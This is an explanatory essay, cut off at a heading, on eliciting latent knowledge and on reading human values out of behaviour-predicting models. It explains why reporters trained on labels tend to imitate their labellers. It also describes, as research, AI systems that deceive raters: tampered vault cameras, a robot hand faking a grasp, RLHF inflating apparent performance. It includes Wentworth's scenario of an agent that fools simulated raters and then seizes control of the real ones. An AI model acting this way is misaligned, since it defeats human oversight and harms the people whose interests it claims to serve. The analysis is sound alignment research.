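# Reading a person's values from a model of their behaviour: how a reporter can learn to imitate its labellers

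## What would it mean to read a person's values out of a model that predicts their behaviour?

AI alignment is the study of how to make artificial intelligence systems do what people want. One of its older problems is that an agent, meaning a system that chooses actions to bring something about, needs a goal, and nobody knows how to write down human values precisely enough to serve as one. Some researchers have therefore tried to learn the values from behaviour, by fitting a utility function (a rule that scores outcomes by how much a person wants them) to the choices people make. Others have suggested training a model only to predict what people will do and then reading their values out of it, on the theory that the model cannot predict well without some internal record of what people care about.

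Sam Marks set out the detour as a plan in a short essay in April 2022. The plan starts with a very good predictor of people. Researchers would elicit what it has learned about what people really want, turn that knowledge into a utility function, and give the function to a reinforcement learning agent, which adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to get higher reward. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, an index page on LessWrong, a forum where many alignment researchers write, lists the essay among the work on the subject.

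Reading values out of a predictive model is attractive partly because prediction is easy to reward. One compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the model. Fitting a utility function directly is more awkward, because somebody must first choose a mathematical form rich enough to represent human values and then find a way to learn its parameters. Using the predictive model also avoids learning the values twice. A capable agent needs an accurate model of the world, and since the world includes people, that model should already include a model of what they value.

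Marks did not expect the plan to work. The essay openly assumes that a good predictor must contain a model of human values, and Marks gives two ways this could be false. People may have no stable values to model. They might act on short-term rules of thumb and give incoherent answers if asked whether a described state of the world was good. Or they may have values that behaviour does not reveal and that can be found only through detailed knowledge of the brain, which a system built to predict behaviour has no reason to acquire. Even if the assumption holds, the model of values that has to be extracted is large and has no clear boundaries. A reader also pointed out, and Marks accepted, a separate weakness in the last step, which is that an agent trained on the right reward can still learn the wrong goal. In the video game CoinRun, an agent rewarded for getting a coin learned to run to the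 end of the level.

Suppose a nurse keeps turning down promotion to ward manager, and a model, the *predictor*, has trained on years of her choices. Some of the numbers it computes to make a prediction are *latent variables*, quantities that nobody observes but that help to predict what people do observe. One of them, say, rises whenever a job would involve confronting colleagues, and it accounts for most of her refusals. To get answers in words, we train another component, the *reporter*, which takes the predictor's internal state and a question and returns an answer. An answer about what a particular person values is a *value report*. The reporter learns from example questions with answers, called *labels*, and whoever gives those answers is a *labeller*. Here the labeller might be the nurse's sister, who is sure that the nurse refuses these jobs out of devotion to her patients.

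### The vault and the diamond

Researchers had written about how to elicit what a predictor has learned before Marks did. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave the problem its usual name, ELK for short, and its standard example. The report was published by the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that does mostly theoretical research, where Christiano and Xu worked.

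Their example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and moving parts, built to protect a diamond. The parts are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI system operates them. The system's central component is a predictor, which takes the current camera view and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts the video the camera will show afterwards. People rate such videos, and the system searches for actions whose predicted video they would rate highly. This works until the search finds a sequence that swaps the diamond for a fake or feeds the camera a false picture, so that the predicted video looks excellent even though the diamond is gone.

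The predictor, however, got the video right. If the camera will show a diamond because a robber will tamper with it, the tampering must figure somewhere in the computation behind the prediction. Christiano and colleagues want a reporter that reveals it. They imagine the reporter as a second output on the same network, sharing all the computation the predictor uses to work out what is happening. Its labels come from easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault, any tampering is clumsy, and people can tell with confidence what happened. They hope that a reporter which answers the easy questions correctly will also answer the hard ones honestly.

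To show how the hope could fail, they suppose that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, which is a set of variables with arrows between them. An arrow from one variable to another means that the second depends on the first. Some variables might be as coarse as whether the diamond is in the room, and others as fine as the voltage on a wire. They suppose that labellers reason with a different Bayes net, made of the concepts people use. The three authors admit that real networks are messier, but reply that it would be odd for a method to work on real networks and fail on such a simple one.

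Two reporters now fit the labels. The *direct translator* computes each human concept from the predictor's variables. Suppose the predictor has a variable for what occupies each point in space, while the owner thinks only in terms of "inside the vault", "in a robber's pack" and "out of the country". The direct translator finds the diamond's position and reports which of these descriptions covers it. The *human simulator* ignores nearly all of the predictor's variables. It predicts what a person would conclude from seeing the video and the actions, and gives that as its answer.

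Let *z* stand for the predictor's variables and *o* for what a labeller can see. The direct translator answers from *T*(*z*), where *T* converts the predictor's variables into human ones. The human simulator answers from *H*(*o*), where *H* is the inference a person would draw from the evidence. The answers match whenever the evidence leads a person to the truth, and the easy cases are chosen so that it does. They differ when the tampering is good enough to fool people, because the diamond is gone according to *T*(*z*) but still on its pedestal according to *H*(*o*). The labels do not determine which reporter training will produce, and if the labellers ever err, the simulator fits the labels better.

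In the nurse's case, *o* is what her sister has seen and heard, and *H*(*o*) is the sister's conclusion that the nurse is devoted to patients. The predictor may also correctly forecast that the nurse would take a job with no patients if it involved no confrontations. A direct translator would draw on the information behind that forecast. A human simulator would repeat the sister's opinion, more fluently and about many more situations than the sister ever considered. An agent acting on the simulator's reports would be serving the values that the sister attributes to the nurse.

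### Narrow questions, and leaving the rest to one's later self

Christiano and colleagues would not have put the question about the nurse to their reporter. They restrict themselves to what they call narrow elicitation, which covers questions that already mean something to the person asking and whose right answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening. One example is whether the diamond is in the room. They list the complexity and incoherence of human values first among the problems they are not engaging with, and they write that asking an AI how good the consequences of an action would be is "way outside the scope".

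One reason for the restriction is that they test a training strategy by looking for a single imaginable case in which it clearly fails, and a failure is clear only if the question has a clear answer. To show what happens without one, they imagine an AI that knows about viruses answering people who think that flu comes from miasma, or bad air. If ten guests fall ill after a party and miasma is the only explanation people have for such a pattern, the AI should presumably answer that miasma was present, but if someone poisoned the guests, it should presumably answer that miasma was not to blame. The concept of miasma is too poorly defined to settle much beyond such cases, and they regard deciding what the AI ought to answer as a problem for philosophy, not machine learning.

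They also think that narrow answers might be enough. If AI systems can keep people safe and leave them room to grow wiser, people can put off the hard questions about what they want. An appendix on "indirect normativity" sketches how this could yield a goal for a powerful AI. The AI is weighing many actions, and each leads to a possible future containing a version of its user. Today's user asks the reporter what happened to each of tomorrow's versions and whether they are what they appear to be on camera. Perhaps the version in the future where the AI locked the door has eaten, while the one in the future where it did not has missed a meal. The user chooses the version he would most trust with the decision. That delegate chooses the next one in the same way, and after many such steps the AI takes the action it predicts the final delegate would like best.

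This scheme learns about values only through people's choices, and nobody asks for a report of the values themselves. The choices of every delegate after today's user have to be predicted, because those delegates do not exist yet. Christiano and colleagues offer the sketch as an illustration and acknowledge its weaknesses. Small errors could add up from one delegate to the next, though they reply that the same is true of anyone who ages normally. The AI might also find it easier to make people contented than to serve them, so the person who judges a future must not be the person living in it.

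Manipulation that nobody can detect is harder to deal with. They imagine a ten-second advertisement, made by a brilliant marketer, that leaves its viewer devoted to making paperclips five years later, though he can find nothing wrong with any step along the way. They tentatively suggest comparing all the futures that seemed equally good in advance, each with a different advertisement, and noticing that hardly any of his future selves care about paperclips. But this comparison misleads when healthy conditions are rare. If most mixtures of air slowly drove people mad, most of the future selves would be mad, so the scheme also needs a presumption in favour of the conditions people are used to.

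The idea has changed little since. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, researcher Mike Winer's 2026 personal account of the Alignment Research Center's work, still favours an AI that keeps its user safe, helps the user learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. Winer considers this the most neglected part of the Center's agenda. The approach is of little use to anyone who needs to know now what a particular person wants, such as a family choosing treatment for a relative who can no longer speak.

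This whole approach depends on teaching a reporter human concepts with value-neutral questions and leaving value judgements to people. In *Learning Extensible Human Concepts Requires Human Values*, which grew out of conversations with Alex Flint, John Wentworth and Adam Shimi, Robert Miles argues that concepts can't be separated from values so cleanly. A powerful AI may propose plans that lead to situations so strange that people's existing concepts don't settle how to classify them. People revise their concepts in such situations, and how they revise them depends on what they care about. Value-neutral questions therefore don't provide the information needed to predict the revision, even if they teach a reporter today's concepts perfectly.

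The argument has more force for some concepts than for others. What counts as a diamond probably depends very little on anybody's values. But suppose that machines have taken over the work of someone's neurons and she behaves just as before. Whether she is safe, or still there at all, depends on what one thinks matters about a person. Christiano and colleagues give a partial answer. They argue that something has already gone wrong once it becomes ambiguous whether people are alive and healthy, so the AI can avoid such futures without classifying them. That rule excludes every ambiguous future, including any that people would have welcomed on reflection. The line of delegates reduces this loss, because each delegate judges only a near future, with concepts that have had time to adapt. But the delegates have to use their own values to adapt those concepts, which is more or less Miles's point.

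### What a value question lacks

The diamond problem is still open. The Alignment Research Center has recast it as mechanistic anomaly detection, which means noticing when a model produces an output for a different reason than it did in training. Matolcsi (2025), writing in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* after leaving the Center, said it had nothing close to a working algorithm. A year later, Winer wrote for the Center that this work was mostly set aside for now. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) gives the Center about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals, which centre on explaining how trained networks work, before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete.

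With a vault, though, there are ways to find out. The owner can install more cameras or have somebody open the door and look. A trusted person can also run the machinery, deliberately tamper with it, and label the result from her knowledge of what she did rather than from the video. Christiano and colleagues do not think extra sensors or human operators will suffice against a capable enough system, but these measures do produce some labels that don't depend on an onlooker's guess.

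Nothing plays these parts in the nurse's case. More footage of her refusing jobs is more behaviour, which the predictor already had. Nobody arranged her motives, so nobody can testify to having done so. The nurse herself comes closest, but she did not plan her reluctance as an operator plans a theft. She has to interpret it much as her sister does, with better access to some of the evidence. Waiting would not settle the question either. If in ten years she is glad to have stayed on the ward, that is one more opinion, from a woman whom those years have changed. A psychologist or another model could supply the label instead, but that would also be a judgment about her.

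The appendix to the 2021 report lists features that together would make it clear that a model knew a better answer than it gave. The question concerns something definite in the world, and the person asking roughly understands that thing's effects. Some feature of the model's computation tracks the thing, which improves the model's predictions. The nurse's case may well meet the tracking condition, since some variable follows whatever makes her refuse. It is less clear that the question concerns something definite. The variable might blend dread of confrontation with a real preference for nursing, in a proportion her sister has no word for, and "what she values" might then describe it about as poorly as "miasma" describes a virus. A value, if there is such a thing, is also a cause of behaviour rather than a part of it, and in a comment under *Returning to ARC* Christiano still counts referring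 to the causes of observations, rather than to the observations themselves, as philosophical work to be done. One can check *T* against the room when the question is about a diamond, but when it is about the nurse, one can check *T* only against what some labeller believes, which is also what a human simulator supplies.

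## Why would training on value labels produce a reporter that imitates the labellers?

Training adjusts a reporter only to make its answers match the labels. As before, *z* stands for the predictor's variables, *o* for what a labeller has seen of the person, and *T*(*z*) for the direct translator's answer. The labeller has only *o* to go on, so we can write the label as *L*(*o*). A reporter receives only *z* and the question, so the human simulator isn't given *o* directly. But a good predictor of people will have worked out what the labeller has seen, so the simulator can recover *o* from *z* and then compute *L*(*o*). Once it has learned its labellers perfectly, its inference *H* is the same as *L*.

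Christiano describes an ideal version of *L* in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches*. This labeller considers every way things might be, discards those that conflict with *o*, and bases the answer on the probabilities of those that remain. A labeller could do this perfectly and still be wrong if *o* is a misleading sample of the person's life.

As long as *o* determines the labeller's answer, a simulator that has learned *L* matches every label, while the translator misses those where *T*(*z*) differs from *L*(*o*).

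### A donor called Dana

Suppose that a predictor has learned when a donor called Dana gives to charity. Let *N* be 1 if a cause's need is great and 0 if it isn't, and let *W* be 1 if others are watching and 0 if they aren't. The log-odds that she gives, meaning the natural logarithm of the chance that she gives divided by the chance that she doesn't, are

−2 + *N* + 3*W*.

If the need is great and others are watching, this comes to 2, and her chance of giving is 0.88. If the need is great but she is alone, it comes to −1, and her chance is 0.27. Great need multiplies her odds of giving by about 2.7, and an audience multiplies them by about 20.

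We ask the reporter whether need or an audience does more to move Dana. The predictor was trained on her bank records, including her private gifts, so a direct translator can compare the predictor's weights for need and audience and answer that an audience does more. Her labellers know her only from fundraising dinners, where they have seen her give to 88 per cent of the causes in great need and 73 per cent of the others. Somebody was always watching at those dinners, so the labellers never saw how she gives without an audience, and they answer that need does more.

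The labellers' conclusion is reasonable given what they see. Take a second donor, Omar, whose log-odds are 1 + *N* whether or not anyone is watching. At a dinner his chances of giving are 0.88 and 0.73, the same as Dana's. At home his chances stay the same, while hers fall to 0.27 and 0.12. The difference between them is *unidentifiable* from the dinners, meaning that the labellers could not tell the two donors apart however many dinners they attended. They will therefore say "need" about both, which is right for Omar but wrong for Dana.

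A human simulator has to give the same report on both donors too. The Alignment Research Center made this point about its vault in *ELK prize results*. If two different worlds produce identical observations, the simulator gives the same answers in both, while the direct translator's answers can differ.

Suppose we train a reporter on 1,000 labelled cases from many people. The labellers are right in 900 of them, either because they have seen the person both in company and alone or because the obvious answer happens to be true, as with Omar. In the other 100, they make the mistake they made about Dana. This is *systematic label error* because anyone who knew what the labellers had seen could have predicted it.

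The usual measure of a reporter's *loss* on a case is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the label, in units called nats. The translator matches 900 labels. If it has to be equally confident throughout, it does best by putting a probability of 0.9 on its answer every time, and its average loss is

−0.9 ln 0.9 − 0.1 ln 0.1 ≈ 0.325 nats per case.

The simulator matches all 1,000 labels, so it can grow as confident as it likes, and its loss approaches zero.

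Random mistakes would not have this effect. Suppose the labellers know the right answer in every case but accidentally write the wrong one in 100 cases, with no pattern. The simulator can predict what they meant to write but not which labels will be wrong, so it too matches 900 labels. (A large network might memorise the 100 errors, but this would not help it with new cases.) Deleting the 100 Dana-like cases also produces a tie, because both reporters match every remaining label.

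| Training labels | Translator's loss (nats per case) | Simulator's loss (nats per case) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 of 1,000 wrong, predictably | 0.325 | near 0 |
| 100 of 1,000 wrong, at random | 0.325 | 0.325 |
| The 100 predictable mistakes deleted | near 0 | near 0 |

A tie does not guarantee that training will produce a translator. After the deletion, none of the labels are about people like Dana, but the reporter will still have to answer questions about them.

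Some reporters fall between a translator and a simulator. Suppose that the labellers have seen 200 of the 1,000 people only in company, and that half of these are like Dana and half like Omar. A reporter could translate for everyone else and hedge on these 200, putting a probability of 0.5 on each answer. Its average loss would be 0.139 nats, less than half the translator's. So a translator can become a simulator gradually, because each thing it learns about where labellers go wrong lowers its loss a little. It could even match every label by adding a single rule, which is to answer "need" about anyone the labellers have seen only in company. That reporter wouldn't simulate the labellers in general, but it would answer the question about Dana no better than a reporter that does.

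In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove general results of this kind. They represent the training set-up as a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show what depends on what, with special nodes for the agent's answers and the score that training maximises. An evaluator scores an answer as correct when it matches the evaluator's own best guess. They show that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every "robustly capable" agent is an evaluation simulator, their term for a human simulator whose labeller need not be human. If the evaluator would make mistakes only outside training, training may still produce an evaluation simulator, provided that the training method does not favour some equally capable agents over others.

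A robustly capable agent is one whose answers stay optimal, by the evaluator's scoring, however the circumstances change. Real networks may fall short of that, and the translator with one added rule does, so the guarantee describes a limit that training approaches, not the result of any given run. The theorems also assume that the agent and its developers share one set of variables and that each question refers unambiguously to one of them. This is too optimistic for value reports, because a question about what Dana values may not refer to anything so definite.

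Friedl and colleagues note that an agent may still have an incentive to be honest if the evaluator's mistakes are just noise. But whether a mistake is noise depends on who is trying to predict it. Some labellers grow careless at the end of a long shift, and their mistakes look random to the researcher who collects the labels. A predictor good enough to detect when a labeller is tired can also predict the careless answers. Improving the predictor therefore makes some of the random error systematic, and a reporter that simulates the labellers then scores higher than an honest one instead of tying with it.

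### Why the simulator comes cheap

When both reporters fit the labels equally well, the outcome depends on which one is easier for training to find. Christiano argued before the 2021 report that it might well be the simulator. In *Teaching ML to answer questions honestly*, he imagines a model that watches several days of video and then answers questions such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. Both reporters need the same model of the world. The translator also needs rules for putting that model into ordinary language, and it takes a lot of information to specify what ordinary words mean. The simulator only has to find the part of the model that represents what the labellers will write. Christiano supposes, for illustration, that the translator's rules take 10,000 bits to specify and the simulator's pointer to that part takes 1,000.

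Label errors can be counted in bits too. A loss of 0.325 nats is about 0.47 bits, so the mistakes about people like Dana add roughly 470 bits to the translator's total for every 1,000 cases, on top of the 9,000 by which it already trails. Even if the translator started 9,000 bits ahead instead, with one label in ten predictably wrong it would lose that lead after about 19,000 labels. These bit counts are invented, and gradient descent, the procedure of small corrections that trains most neural networks, does not add up bits. But the penalty for errors grows with every batch of labels, so it can overtake a fixed head start. Christiano concludes that if we keep collecting data, keep making mistakes and do nothing clever about them, training will converge on the simulator however much the procedure favoured the translator at the start.

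In the vault example, Christiano and colleagues treat label errors as a secondary problem. They reason that if training would favour the translator when the labels were perfect, it would also do so when they were very nearly perfect. They think that careful labellers, with an AI critic to point out possible mistakes, could perhaps get the error rate down to one in a billion. That is conceivable when the question is whether a diamond is in a room, but nobody judges motives nearly that reliably.

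Values are also a hard case because the predictor already models people. A model that predicts camera footage could, in principle, contain a great deal of knowledge about diamonds and very little about their owners. Christiano and colleagues doubt that any realistic predictor would be so ignorant of people, and they think a reporter trained jointly with the predictor would almost inevitably reuse the predictor's knowledge of people. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano writes that predicting a human's answer is an especially natural thing to learn for an AI whose task already requires it to predict humans, which is our predictor's whole task. Labelling is itself a behaviour, so when a dinner guest writes "need" beside Dana's name, a model of what people do and say ought to forecast that label in the same way as it forecasts Dana's gifts. This last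 step is an inference from the set-up rather than a measurement, but it suggests that a reporter could simulate the labellers using almost nothing beyond what the predictor already contains.

One could keep the predictor from learning about its labellers. Christiano considered this for the general problem and, according to a summary posted under his essay, concluded that it would be hard to do. With values it would also defeat the purpose, because a predictor that knows nothing about how people judge one another will be poor at predicting people. The reporter might also still imitate its labellers. Christiano and colleagues point out that if the predictor had no model of humans for the reporter to use, the reporter could learn its own, and that this might be simpler than translating.

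The same richness might also make the translator easy to specify, however. In *Alignment By Default* (2020), John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, observes that networks trained only to predict often represent trees in some simple way, such as by the activity of a single neuron. He explains this by saying that "tree" is a natural abstraction, his term for a concept that summarises the information about an object that is relevant to things far away from it. He gives about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems will likewise end up with a simple representation of human values. If they do, the translator too may need little more than a pointer to that representation, which would remove most of its 9,000-bit handicap.

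A reader of the essay replied that such a system would also represent what people say about values, probably with a separate concept for each group whose statements it had to predict. If the labels come from what people say, those concepts will fit the labels better than values do, and the more such concepts there are, the more likely it is that one of them will fit best. Wentworth accepted the argument. He wrote that this was exactly why he expected the approach to fail even if values did have a simple representation, and that his estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance of success in that case had more or less come from it. His remaining hope was that the labels would be too noisy to reveal the labelling process.

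In Dana's case, the predictor must forecast what dinner guests, a charity's staff and donors themselves say about donors. If dinner guests supplied the 1,000 labels, the concept of what dinner guests say fits all of them, while the concept of what moves donors fits 900. Training on these labels would therefore favour what the guests say, even if the reporter could point to either concept equally easily.

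A reporter also learns about its labellers from how they word their labels. In a comment on Christiano's essay on the naive strategy, a reader pointed out that many different strings of words can all be a correct answer, and that a model which has to produce the labeller's own words needs a fairly good understanding of how the labeller thinks. Christiano agreed that something would have to be done about this. Value reports are especially prone to the problem, because several guests might agree on every fact about Dana, yet one might call her generous, another dutiful and another fond of applause.

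### Errors that follow a rule

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), states the argument from error bluntly in MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. People who rate an AI's outputs make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", he writes, so the explanation that best predicts their ratings is a psychological one that includes the errors. He stresses that this is a fact about people and their answers, not about the learning algorithm. If he is right, a better algorithm will not avoid the problem and may well find the psychological explanation sooner.

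Yudkowsky made a related point in an earlier piece, *Look where I'm pointing, not at my finger*. A user labels examples by pressing a button, hoping that a machine will learn the category the labels point to. But the best possible classifier of the button presses will always take account of the person pressing the button. Christiano and colleagues read Yudkowsky as tentatively optimistic about avoiding this problem with the machine learning of the time, but as expecting it to arise with more powerful systems.

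The important part of the claim is that the errors are compactly describable. One short rule covers all 100 mistakes about people like Dana: labellers overlook the audience when they have never seen the person without one. Describing 100 slips of the pen would take a list of 100 entries. Errors can also depend on how a question is worded. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* argues that different ways of asking people about their values will interact differently with their biases, and that asking which of two things they prefer may get a less accurate answer than asking which they prefer in light of a particular argument. If so, some errors are predictable from the wording alone, which the reporter always has.

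An obvious objection is that neural networks can learn well despite many wrong labels, so 100 bad labels in 1,000 should not matter. Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, trained networks on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, after adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The networks still classified more than 90 per cent of the test digits correctly. Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, prove a result about symmetric noise, in which a wrong label is equally likely to be any of the wrong answers. For certain kinds of network, the harm from such noise disappears with enough data if the probability of a wrong label is below (*K* − 1)/*K*, where *K* is the number of possible answers. That threshold is a half when there are two answers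 and nine-tenths when there are ten.

The network can still learn the digits because the random labels cancel out. A hundred of them spread over ten digits give each digit about ten, and the one correct label brings the right digit to 11. That margin is tiny, but the right digit is always ahead, so the network learns it given enough examples. The labels about Dana have no such margin. If 20 dinner guests label her case, all 20 will write "need", and if 200 do, we will have 200 wrong labels and a more confident reporter. Rolnick and colleagues found that networks also tolerate errors biased towards easily confused digits. But a network can learn from such labels only while the right digit remains the most common label for its own kind of image, and for people like Dana the most common label is wrong.

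A network trained on noisy labels in effect learns the answer that labellers typically give. With handwritten digits, the typical answer is the true one, so the experiments are good evidence that careless mistakes will not ruin a value reporter. They don't show which reporter we get when the typical answer is wrong. If anything, they suggest that a network will learn the labellers' usual opinion of Dana very accurately, even from very messy data.

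In a 2023 dialogue, *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, Eli Tyre presses Wentworth on Yudkowsky's claim, asking whether an AI with a great many examples of happy people wouldn't learn a pretty good concept of happiness. Wentworth thinks it would, and that it would hardly need the labels, but he doubts that training on ratings would aim the AI at that concept. Wherever happiness and high ratings differed during training, an AI that pursued ratings would score better, so he expects the AI to end up aimed at its own model of the rating process. He is describing an agent's goals, but the same reasoning applies to a reporter. The predictor may well contain a variable for what motivates Dana, but training on the labels favours a reporter that reads the variable for what people say about her.

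Tyre's best objection is that an AI has no clear model of its raters early in training, so it might first learn simple rules, such as that hurting people is bad, and these might survive once it knows more. Tyre partly retracts this a little later, allowing that perhaps every piece of feedback is at least weak evidence for conforming to the rating process. This is the same point as the one about labels never counting against the simulator, reached by a different argument.

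The order in which real networks learn things matters, and a theorem about ideal agents cannot settle its effect. But learning order is unlikely to favour honesty in a value reporter, because the predictor has finished training, and already contains a detailed model of the labellers, before anybody supplies the first label. Optimists therefore have to hope that honest translation is the simplest way to use the predictor's knowledge. Christiano reports, in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, that a large share of the optimistic machine learning researchers he has talked to expect some strategy to make capable models generalise honestly. That may happen where the labels are accurate. Where they are predictably wrong, honest translation fits them worse than imitation does, so it has to be enough simpler to make up for the difference.

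### Acting on the reports

Suppose that an agent manages Dana's charitable budget and takes its goal from the simulator's report that need moves her. It will find the neediest causes and send them money quietly, since that costs less than a dinner. The predictor forecasts that Dana, left to decide for herself, would have made 27 of every 100 such gifts. On reflection, she might be glad of the other 73, or she might be furious. The agent has no reason to find out, because the report left out the audience.

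In the dialogue with Tyre, Wentworth argues that an approximate account of human values does little harm if it is roughly right everywhere, and that trouble comes from regions where it is far off. The labellers' account of Dana is accurate at dinners, but extending it to her private life overestimates her giving to needy causes by a factor of more than three. A machine with access to her bank account will mostly be dealing with her private life.

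The damage can be worse if the agent consults the reporter about each plan before it picks one. The agent then looks for the plan with the highest *L*(*o*), where *o* is what the labellers would see if it carried the plan out. It can raise that score by improving Dana's life or by making her life look better to others, and in a long search the winning plans will tend to be those that look better than they are by the widest margin. Wentworth gives a milder example. He estimates that queues take up about 95 per cent of a day at a theme park but only about 30 per cent of his memory of it. A system that maximised visitors' later ratings would improve the rides and leave the queues alone. In a well-known case from robotics, people judged videos of a simulated hand, and the hand learned to look as if it had grasped an object when it had not.

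*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies the problem formally for reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a system to act in ways people rate highly. The paper assumes that the raters see only part of what happens, and proves that under certain conditions the method is guaranteed to produce a system that makes its performance look better than it is, goes out of its way to make a good impression, or does both. Knowing exactly what the raters cannot see, and allowing for it, is sometimes enough for the ratings to determine what people want, up to a constant that makes no difference. In other realistic cases, an ambiguity remains that no further feedback of the same kind would remove. The example of Dana and Omar is one of these cases if dinners are all that anyone will ever see.

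Wentworth's more extreme examples involve an agent powerful enough to take over the rating process. It might perfect the few snapshots a rater would see and do whatever it wanted with everything else, or lock the raters into suits that force their fingers onto the approval button. Tyre replies that simulated trials would penalise such behaviour. Wentworth answers that an agent with a good model of its training would leave simulated raters alone because the real raters would mark it down for interfering, and that the same reasoning would lead it to take control of the real raters once it could. He also notes that Yudkowsky's claim describes what happens if an AI optimises hard for human ratings, not whether training on labelled examples produces such an AI.

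## Is there a fact about a person's values apart from what people judge them to be?

A direct translator can do better than a human simulator only if the predictor contains something to translate. In Dana's case it seemed to, because her chance of giving depended on two weights, one larger than the other. But the question put to the reporter was which of two things influences her more, and that is a question about causes. An agent spending her money needs to know what she wants, and habits, fears and mistakes also cause her behaviour.

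Better evidence about her behaviour would not close this gap. Christiano imagines having unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He calls this the *easy goal inference problem* because it removes every practical obstacle to learning how the person behaves, yet he considers it wide open.

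The table does not mark which entries are mistakes. If Dana gives nothing to a cause when she is alone, she may not care about it, or she may care and forget. An AI that copies the table will also give nothing when she forgets. To do better than Dana at getting what she wants, it must treat some of her behaviour as error, so it needs a model of her errors, which Christiano calls "the main affair". Checking how well that model predicts her behaviour, the usual test of a model, may not show whether it is right, because two models of her errors can predict equally well but imply that she wants different things.

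Steinhardt and Evans give an example of how much the error model matters. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and leaves it until the last day. One inference program modelled her as choosing optimally apart from random noise. After six days of delay, it assigned a very high probability to the conclusion that finishing the paper was worth less to her than the effort. A second program allowed for the possibility that she gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, as procrastinators do, and it never assigned that conclusion a high probability. When she finally did the work, the first program attributed the whole episode to noise, and its estimate returned roughly to where it had started.

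More data would help to choose between those two programs, because they make different predictions. On a third account, Alice enjoys working against a deadline and makes no mistake at all. More data would not help to test this account, because that Alice could make exactly the same choices.

Simple error models work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving from one place to another, but Christiano doubts that they will work for designing a city or running a company. Progress in cognitive science might answer the question, but he thinks it is much more likely to show that the question was not well defined.

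### The agent and her anti-rational twin

Mindermann and Armstrong, in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a formal version of this difficulty. They split a person into two parts. The *reward function*, *R*, represents what the person wants by giving each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1. The *planner*, *p*, takes a reward function and produces a *policy*, which is a rule for what to do in every situation. The planner contains all the person's good sense and biases. A pair (*p*, *R*) is compatible with the person if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is her actual policy. The observer knows π completely, as in Christiano's table.

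Suppose the nurse has to choose between her ward and a promotion, and she stays on the ward. Here are two accounts of her:

- **Agent:** *R*(stay) = 1, *R*(promotion) = −1, and she picks the option with the higher score.
- **Anti-rational twin:** *R*(stay) = −1, *R*(promotion) = 1, and she picks the option with the lower score.

Every compatible pair has such a twin. Let −*p* be the planner that treats each reward function as its opposite, so that −*p*(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then −*p*(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. The twin wants the opposite of everything the agent wants, but makes exactly the mistakes that lead her to behave the same way, so no choice the nurse could make would tell us which of the two she is.

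Every reward function is compatible with every policy, because for any policy there is a planner that outputs it whatever the reward function. So behaviour can't rule out any reward function unless we assume something about the planner.

Because of this, an assistant that has to act on the nurse's behalf could do very badly. A policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best policy under a given reward function. Whatever the assistant does, its regret under some reward function compatible with the nurse's behaviour is at least half the largest regret any policy could have under any such function. The proof uses the compatible reward function with the widest gap between the best policy and the worst. If the assistant scores in the bottom half of that gap, its regret is at least half the gap. If it scores in the top half, its regret is at least half the gap when the reward function is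 reversed, and the reversed function fits the nurse's behaviour just as well.

Mindermann and Armstrong's main result is that choosing the simplest explanation, as scientists usually do when many theories fit their data, doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Every compatible pair can reproduce π, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for π. But the programs for some absurd pairs are hardly any longer than that. One such pair combines a reward of zero for everything with a planner that outputs π whatever the reward, so the nurse wants nothing. Another gives a reward of 1 to whatever she does and 0 to anything else, so she wants exactly what she does at each moment and never errs. A third, the twin of the second, implies that she errs every time.

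A sensible pair probably needs a longer program, because it must specify when she errs and by how much. Mindermann and Armstrong mention an experiment on anchoring, in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. A sensible account of those people would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The twin of a sensible pair needs only a couple of extra minus signs, so simplicity hardly distinguishes a person's values from their exact opposite.

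Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the absurd pairs are among the simplest, given a programming language that can express operations such as negation briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible pair is much longer, because nobody has defined "sensible" precisely enough to prove it.

Critics have objected that the argument would also apply to physics. Physicists explain what happens by combining laws with initial conditions, but someone could instead treat the entire history of the universe as one enormous law with no initial conditions. If simplicity can't rule out such tricks, it should fail in physics, and it doesn't. Defenders reply that physics has a natural place to make the division, while human choice doesn't. Where physicists make the division also matters less, provided their predictions are right. An assistant acts on the reward function alone, so a bad division can make it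 act badly even when every prediction is correct.

The theorem is also about what can be inferred from behaviour, whereas a reporter reads *z*, the predictor's variables. In the pair on which the nurse wants nothing, the planner contains the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour. If that program works by scoring each job for the good she could do her patients, the score is still there, as part of the planner. So a predictor may well contain a variable that functions as a value. But predictive accuracy can't justify calling that variable a value, or reading it as positive rather than negative, and philosophers and alignment researchers disagree about what could.

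### Values as something in the head

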